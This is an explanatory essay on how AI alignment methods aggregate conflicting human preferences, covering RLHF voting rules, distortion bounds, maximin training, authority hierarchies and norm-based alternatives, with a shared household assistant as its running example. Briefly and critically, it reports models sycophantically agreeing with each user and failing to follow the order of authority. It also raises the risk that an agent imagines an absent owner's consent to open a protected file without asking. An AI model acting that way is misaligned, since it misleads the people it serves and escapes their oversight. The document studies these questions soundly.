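Many developers first replace the individual choices with the majority's choice for each pair. The scores then rank answers by the number of majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. Under this rule, C comes first. Neither method selects A, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so the 20 people who would lose nine or ten units without A have no more influence per person than anyone else.

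The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike. Critics say this rewards blandness. The rule's ranking also depends on which answers people compare. Suppose the list contains five paraphrases of B, and people choose between these at random. C still wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, but each version of B now wins only 54 per cent, because most of its comparisons are with other versions of B. C therefore overtakes B, although nobody's preferences have changed. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

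In practice, a single formula has to score every answer to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. The survey describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that add up weighted features of an answer. Such a model can score one answer below another even if everyone prefers the first, because the formula that best fits all the comparisons together may get a unanimous preference wrong. RLHF can therefore violate even the Pareto condition.

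The outcome also depends on how hard the developer trains the language model to get high scores. A model trained to maximise its score would always give the Borda winner. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a system that instead picks between two options with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features and that the system faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. Each person's expected utility is then the same as if the system drew one of the labellers at random for each question and copied that labeller's choice. A group that supplies a tenth of the labels therefore makes, in effect, a tenth of the decisions.

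Like the coin toss that decides whether Alice or Bob picks the plan, this lottery gives people no reason to lie. Whoever recruits the labellers sets the odds, usually without thinking of them as weights.

### How much total utility can be lost?

If people always choose the answer they prefer, their comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer it. Mistakes give some indication, because people make more of them when two answers are close. Suppose the people in the table pick the better of two answers 73 per cent of the time when the answers are ten units apart, and less often when the gap is smaller. The 20 people who care most then pick A fairly consistently, while the others choose almost at random. A wins slightly more than half its comparisons with each rival, so the Borda rule selects A, which has the highest total utility.

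More reliable choices remove this advantage. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how reliably people choose. When two answers are a full unit apart, people pick the better one 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if β is 4. If each person makes only one comparison and the list of answers is long, no method can guarantee a distortion below

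(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.07 when β is 4 and 5 when β is 10.

An example with β at 4 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 17 per cent of people value answer D at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value D at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group nearly always picks D and the second leans slightly against it, so D wins half its comparisons overall. Every other answer also wins half. A developer therefore can't tell from the data which answer is D, and with a long list of answers will almost certainly choose a different one. The average utility is then 0.083, when D would have given 0.17.

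When β is large, RLHF's distortion can be at least about β, roughly twice this minimum. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion cannot exceed the square of the expression above, a limit of 4.3 when β is 4. But this result assumes that the developer doesn't restrict how far training moves the language model from its starting point. Developers usually penalise such movement, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In the paper's example, most comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model scores that answer accurately but ranks two others in the wrong order, and the penalty largely confines the language model to those two.

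These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Following a random labeller lost only a limited share of the highest possible total utility, because the data contained no small group with very strong preferences against a nearly indifferent majority. But they had to estimate people's utilities from the same sort of comparisons, so the estimates may understate how strongly some people feel.

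Gölz and colleagues' theorems also assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. This assumption sets an exchange rate between people's utilities, because it treats a person who chooses more consistently as having stronger preferences. If Alice is merely more careful than Bob when she compares answers, the method will overstate the strength of her preferences.

### Nash learning and the Nash product

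The method with the lowest guaranteed distortion is *Nash learning from human feedback*. It is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game can do better by changing strategy alone, and does not maximise the Nash product. The developer sets up a game between two versions of the language model, which a version wins if a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The trained model follows the equilibrium strategy, so no rival would beat it in more than half of all comparisons.

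If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. In the table with three groups, that answer is C, which has the lowest total and gives 20 people nothing. If zero is the disagreement point, C's Nash product is zero and B's is the highest. The guarantee about distortion doesn't help here, because the people in the table never make mistakes. If majority votes produce a cycle, as they did for Alice, Bob and Carol, the equilibrium is a lottery over the answers in the cycle.

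Maximising the actual Nash product, or following maximin, requires better data, because one comparison per person can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences. Asking each person twice helps to separate the two cases. Indifferent people who choose at random repeat their first reply 50 per cent of the time, while people who pick a clear favourite 90 per cent of the time repeat theirs 82 per cent of the time. According to the survey, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population, under some conditions on the form of people's utilities. A developer could then optimise any welfare function, but only by recording which replies came from the same person, and standard RLHF pools them anonymously.

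### Training for a chosen welfare function

Some researchers state their aggregation rule openly. An early example is *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which first shows what a single reward model does to a minority. In its data on film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A small language model trained on the pooled comparisons wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. The paper also proves a lower bound on the harm that a single reward model does to a group. This bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks.

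Their remedy is to sort people into groups by their choices, fit a reward model to each group and train the language model to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups. Zhong and colleagues, also in 2024, analysed training with several parties' rewards under the sum, the Nash product and leximin. According to *MPO* (2025), training for maximin amounts to maximising a weighted sum whose weights make the best achievable result as low as possible. These weights follow from which groups are hardest to satisfy, so the designer doesn't choose them.

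Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three rules by training small language models to reproduce the answers that different groups give in opinion surveys. Each group's reward measures how closely the model matches its views. One rule averages the groups' rewards, and another uses only the lowest. The third, their own, is close to a weighted sum that gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. A group whose record of past scores is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The record keeps 80 per cent of its old value at each step, so past scores fade quickly, as in the methods that discount past benefits.

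The table shows the average score across groups, followed by the score of the worst-off group. In the first three rows, the model ranked the possible survey answers, and in the last row it predicted the share of people who gave each answer.

| Model and groups | Average rule | Lowest-reward rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | **0.511, 0.461** |
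| Llama, countries | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | **0.536, 0.487** |
| Llama, US groups | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, **0.294** | **0.499**, 0.285 |
| Gemma, countries (shares) | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | **0.861, 0.843** |

For Llama and the countries, using only the lowest reward raised the worst-off group's score by 0.014 and lowered the average by 0.075. The adaptive rule raised both. Its largest gain over the average rule for the worst-off group was 28 per cent, for Gemma in the first row. On another task, however, the smallest model had a higher average score under the lowest-reward rule (0.823) than under the adaptive rule (0.780).

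These results are better evidence about training than about maximin as an ideal. If a model had maximised the worst-off group's overall score, no other rule could have given that group more. But the lowest-reward rule combines the rewards separately for each question, and a different group may be worst off each time. The table compares scores over all questions. The same difference exists between equalising Alice's and Bob's benefits week by week and equalising their totals. Training on one group's reward at a time also discards the information in the other groups' rewards.

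A developer can avoid part of the conflict by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to a model that takes a user's group memberships as input. With enough data, the method achieves Gölz and colleagues' optimal bound for every group at once, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison per person.

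The first test of the new method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison from each person for training. Each group's ratio was the utility of the best fixed lottery over the coffees divided by the utility that the group received, so lower is better. The ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, 1.08 under the new method and 1.12 under random choice. Ordinary Nash learning gave higher average utility than random choice but left several groups worse off. In a second test, a language model playing different characters rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The ratios were 1.36 for ordinary Nash learning, 1.07 for the new method and 1.74 for random choice.

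This works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's. But Alice and Bob share a robot, so any decision about how it spends the afternoon applies to both of them.

When everyone has to live with the same decision, the designer can instead maximise the sum subject to a minimum for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this still maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. They calculated the effects for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Both the plain sum and RLHF left some people worse off than a random choice would have. A minimum prevented this, but average utility fell further as the minimum rose. Most of the drop in average utility was due to a few people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everybody else's.

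A welfare function can also decide whose opinions a developer pays to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who can afford human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons and uses an AI system to predict the rest. The method measures how accurately the labels represent each person and combines these accuracies with the power formula that runs from the sum to maximin. With the power set to −5 and double weight for a chosen group, it spends more of the budget on people whose preferences the AI system predicts poorly. In tests on simulated people, this recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the average benefit of using true labels for every comparison. But the formula equalises only how well the developer knows people's preferences, so a person whose preferences are known perfectly can still lose every conflict when the language model is trained.

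### Ranking principals by authority

Training determines how a model tends to answer people in general. When particular people give a deployed assistant conflicting instructions, its developer's published rules mostly specify whose instructions take precedence. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" that puts the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar order of trust, but not a strict one. It compares a business that builds on Claude to a relatively trusted employer. The business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

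An order of authority requires no exchange rate between utilities. Suppose an online shop tells its assistant to discuss only the shop's own products, and a customer asks how one of them compares with a rival's. The assistant declines, even if the comparison would help the customer a great deal and barely harm the shop, whereas an agent maximising the sum of their utilities would answer. The protections for users resemble the minimum in Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, except that they rule out certain kinds of treatment instead of guaranteeing a level of utility. For example, Claude should still tell the customer that it can't help with the request, so that the customer can look elsewhere.

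Authority alone can't settle a conflict between two users of equal rank. Anthropic's constitution lets the business say who is in charge of what, so one user might direct a project's design and another its budget. This suits a company, but Alice and Bob have nobody above them to divide the decisions. Tests by Yang and colleagues showed that models don't reliably follow the order of authority even when it is clear.

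## Should the agent aggregate preferences at all?

Every rule so far combines the principals' utilities into one ranking of plans. Some critics think this is the wrong task. They would rather have the agent follow norms that its principals agree on, respect rights that no total can override, or ask when people disagree.

Suppose Alice, Bob and their lodger Carol share an AI assistant that manages a household budget of €6,000 a year. A lathe for the workshop and a greenhouse cost €3,000 each, and a new heater for Carol's cold room costs €2,000. They can afford any two of the three.

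| Plan | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lathe and greenhouse | 10 | 8 | 0 | **18** |
| Lathe and heater | 9 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Greenhouse and heater | 1 | 7 | 5 | 13 |

An agent that maximises the sum of utilities chooses the only plan in which Carol is cold. It would choose the lathe and heater if it used either leximin or the Nash product (with zero as the disagreement point).

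### From preferences to norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first point out that these numbers leave out people's reasons, because a preference only ranks options. Carol might want the heater because she feels the cold, or because she thinks everyone in the house should have a warm room. Her utility could be 5 in either case, but only in the second would she want the assistant to put Bob's broken radiator ahead of a treat for her. On their account, people judge options by several separate values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and only then form a preference.

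A principal sometimes can't weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra €100 in one country would decide the choice, and it probably wouldn't. No utility function can represent such incomplete preferences, so the weighted sum is missing a term for that person.

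A defender of the sum can reply that a rational agent has to fill these gaps, because otherwise it could trade its way to a loss. Suppose an agent can't rank either a new lathe or a scratched one against a greenhouse. It might swap the new lathe for the greenhouse, and then the greenhouse for the scratched lathe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that an agent that remembers past offers can keep its gaps and avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Whether such an agent would end up acting as if it had filled the gaps is still disputed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent, which even a spiteful person's preferences can be.

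"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that an agent should follow the norms appropriate to its role. A good personal assistant, for example, doesn't pretend to know which of two hard-to-compare options is better, and it refuses to harm other people for its user. The paper argues that when an agent serves several people, everyone with a stake in it should negotiate the norms. It also argues that calculating how a single AI system should serve all of humanity's preferences would be intractable, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial.

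Much of this argument applies only weakly to a household budget. With three people and €6,000, the calculation is tractable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single reward function for narrow choices such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. Alice and Bob could probably compare a lathe with a greenhouse in the same way. It is harder to settle whether Carol's heater belongs on the same scale, and who decides that.

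### Fair principles instead of a correct theory

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even a designer who had found the correct moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about what matters. Building the theory into a powerful AI system would impose it on everyone who disagreed. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs can all regard as fair. People might already agree on some of these for different reasons, as many do on human rights. They could also ask what they would choose in Rawls's original position, or discuss the principles and vote.

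This argument is compatible with aggregation. Gabriel's list of candidate principles includes the total interest of everyone, weighted in favour of the worst-off. If Alice, Bob and Carol all agreed that the assistant should maximise an equal-weight sum, Gabriel's argument would support doing so. It is an objection only to designers who choose the sum for them because they think utilitarianism is true.

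People may also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Gabriel cites a review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but interpreted them in substantially different ways. Alice might think that fairness means spending equal amounts on everyone, while Carol thinks it means heating every room first. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) object that the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when several parties are involved. The household assistant could meet all three standards and still need some other way to decide what to buy.

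### Spending the budget without a sum

**Agreed norms.** The three could agree in advance that repairs come before improvements and that they will take turns choosing the improvement. If it is Alice's turn, the assistant buys the heater and the lathe. Nobody has to compare Alice's 9 with Bob's 7, but the assistant would have to use its discretion to decide whether replacing a weak heater is a repair or an improvement. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence of the same problem in AI training, where the written principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of the comparisons that people label. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that the people who label the data then have too much unexamined discretion over which principle takes priority.

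**Rights.** Gabriel describes rights as individuals' claims against a group that resist aggregation. If everyone in the house has a right to a heated room, the assistant must reject the lathe and greenhouse, even if their total were 1,000. It still can't choose between the other two plans, because Carol gets her heater under both, and Alice and Bob disagree. Gabriel notes that human rights not to be harmed, which have wide support, also leave many choices open, and that rights to goods such as housing give more guidance but have less support.

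A right can also take the form of a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and suggest letting the copyright holders refuse. The scope of a veto matters, because if all three housemates could block any purchase, Bob could block Carol's heater until he got his greenhouse.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think negotiated norms need a further limit, because people with bad values may negotiate bad norms. They want AI systems to pursue competence within constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which the systems never break, even for a better result. If all three housemates asked the assistant to forge an invoice for their insurer, it should refuse. This is a good answer to harmful agreements, but it doesn't help with the budget, because all three plans are honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan leave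 such choices to the people concerned.

In a majority vote, the lathe and greenhouse beat each of the other plans by two votes to one. One advantage of voting, as Gabriel points out, is that people have endorsed the result or at least taken part in the procedure, which can make the decision legitimate as well as defensible. But if Alice and Bob vote together every year, Carol may never get her heater. If she has a right to it, the vote is between the other two plans, and it ties unless Carol takes a side.

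Negotiation can break the tie. Alice and Bob might agree to buy the heater and the lathe this year and save the remaining €1,000 towards a greenhouse next year. Carol's bargaining position depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if talks fail. If the majority then decides, Alice and Bob have no need to offer her anything. If each person instead takes a third of the money, Carol can buy the heater herself, so she has no reason to accept less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this problem and say that a fair agreement may require a fair starting position, or terms that nobody could reasonably reject.

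**Separate agents.** Each person could have their own assistant and €2,000. Carol would buy her heater, but Alice and Bob couldn't afford anything on the list this year unless they pooled their money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider separate systems an acceptable fallback when they have little effect on other people, since the parties lose only the benefit of cooperating. They accept that it is dangerous when the systems can do serious harm to others, as with Critch's two nations.

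**Reporting the disagreement.** The assistant could explain who gains and loses under each of the three plans and ask the housemates to decide. It can first discard any plan that isn't Pareto optimal. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends relying on such comparisons, on which nobody disagrees, and keeping every option that remains. That would rule out buying only the lathe, since adding the greenhouse helps Alice and Bob and leaves Carol no worse off. All three plans in the table would remain.

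Current assistants may not report disagreements well. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that training on human approval teaches language models to agree with whoever is talking to them. Alice might ask the assistant in private whether the lathe is the best use of the money, and Bob might ask the same about the greenhouse. If it agrees with both, its answers look balanced overall, but Alice and Bob each arrive at the house meeting believing the assistant is on their side.

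Vishwarupe and colleagues want an assistant to acknowledge the limits of its own view, point out when reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for a good reason, not because a user insists. In a small test on contested questions (198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o), both models shifted towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons. Newer models may do better, and the test didn't involve several users sharing one assistant. The test also required a standard for what counts as a good reason, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people could dispute whose standard to use.

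### Does the question return one level up?

A defender of aggregation can point out that the household needs some way to adopt the norm "repairs before improvements". If Alice objects to it and Carol supports it, they face the same kind of disagreement as before. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* makes this point about constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles. The list itself comes from aggregating people's preferences about principles. Gabriel concedes that a vote on principles may run into the paradoxes of social choice again, "raising the prospect of regress".

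A later proposal, which Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel both helped to write, shows how easily an aggregation rule comes back. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate the agreement that people would reach if they had unlimited time and information. In their formal version, the ideal agreement is the one with the largest Nash product. Since finding it can be expensive, the agent chooses between methods, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, by maximising

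expected Nash product − cost of using the method

On this view, a rule is a stored result of earlier bargaining. A ban on noise after 10 p.m. approximates what neighbours would usually agree to, so an agent should make an exception for a New Year's Eve party if it knows they have all consented. A stored result can also be a set of weights on people's welfare, and Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. The Nash product defines the goal, and a weighted sum can serve as a shortcut to it. Levine and colleagues present the product as only one way to formalise the ideal, and they mention alternatives that don't require measuring anyone's gains, such as choosing terms that nobody could reasonably reject.

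The regress argument shows that norms can't replace aggregation entirely. But choosing between norms is often easier than choosing between individual actions. Alice, Bob and Carol might all accept "repairs before improvements", since none of them knows whose heater will fail next. When everybody accepts a norm, there is no need to set weights or find a common unit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on norms far more readily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. The weighted sum leads to a regress too, because somebody has to choose the weights, and the principals may disagree about them.

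If the housemates can't agree on a norm either, the argument applies in full again. They then need a vote, a coin toss or some other rule for combining their views, and whoever loses may ask why that rule should bind them. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that present methods don't adequately answer this question. They find that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to give morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy. Their criticism therefore applies to written principles as well as pooled preferences.

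### When there is nobody to ask

An agent that works alone for long periods can't refer every disagreement back to its principals. Suppose a pipe bursts while all three housemates are travelling, and the repair would use up the money for the lathe. The norm about repairs covers this case. But if a cheap repair would ruin Bob's flower beds and an expensive one would spare them, the assistant has to decide by itself.

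Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let the assistant follow the norm the housemates *would* have agreed on. To work that out, it has to estimate how much the flower beds matter to Bob and how much the extra cost matters to the others. These are largely the same estimates it would need to maximise a sum or a product, and it could get them just as wrong.

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models can reason about hypothetical agreements. They wrote 240 cases for AI agents, including one about whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. Following the usual rule was right in the 120 easy cases, while breaking it in the 120 hard ones would benefit everyone, including the person it normally protects. Four models did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones when told to follow rules. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect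 on both, but wrote the longest answers. Letting them choose the method first somewhat shortened their answers to the easy cases and kept accuracy fairly high.

The researchers labelled the correct answers themselves, based on what an ideal negotiation would produce. The test therefore shows that models can do this kind of reasoning, but not that the real owner of the file would have consented. This matters because many rules exist to make an agent ask, and an agent that can imagine the owner's consent can use it as an excuse to act without asking. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest basing the method on impartial deliberation. That could stop the simulated agreement from favouring whoever has the most bargaining power, but the agent would still be guessing what absent people think.

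The need to act alone is thus a good argument for using some aggregation rule in urgent decisions that no norm covers. Most of the household's decisions aren't like that. The decision about the lathe can wait until everyone is home, and the assistant can often choose a temporary repair that is easy to undo. Its owners can also limit how much it may spend between reports. If they set fewer such limits, the assistant will more often have to weigh their interests without consulting them.
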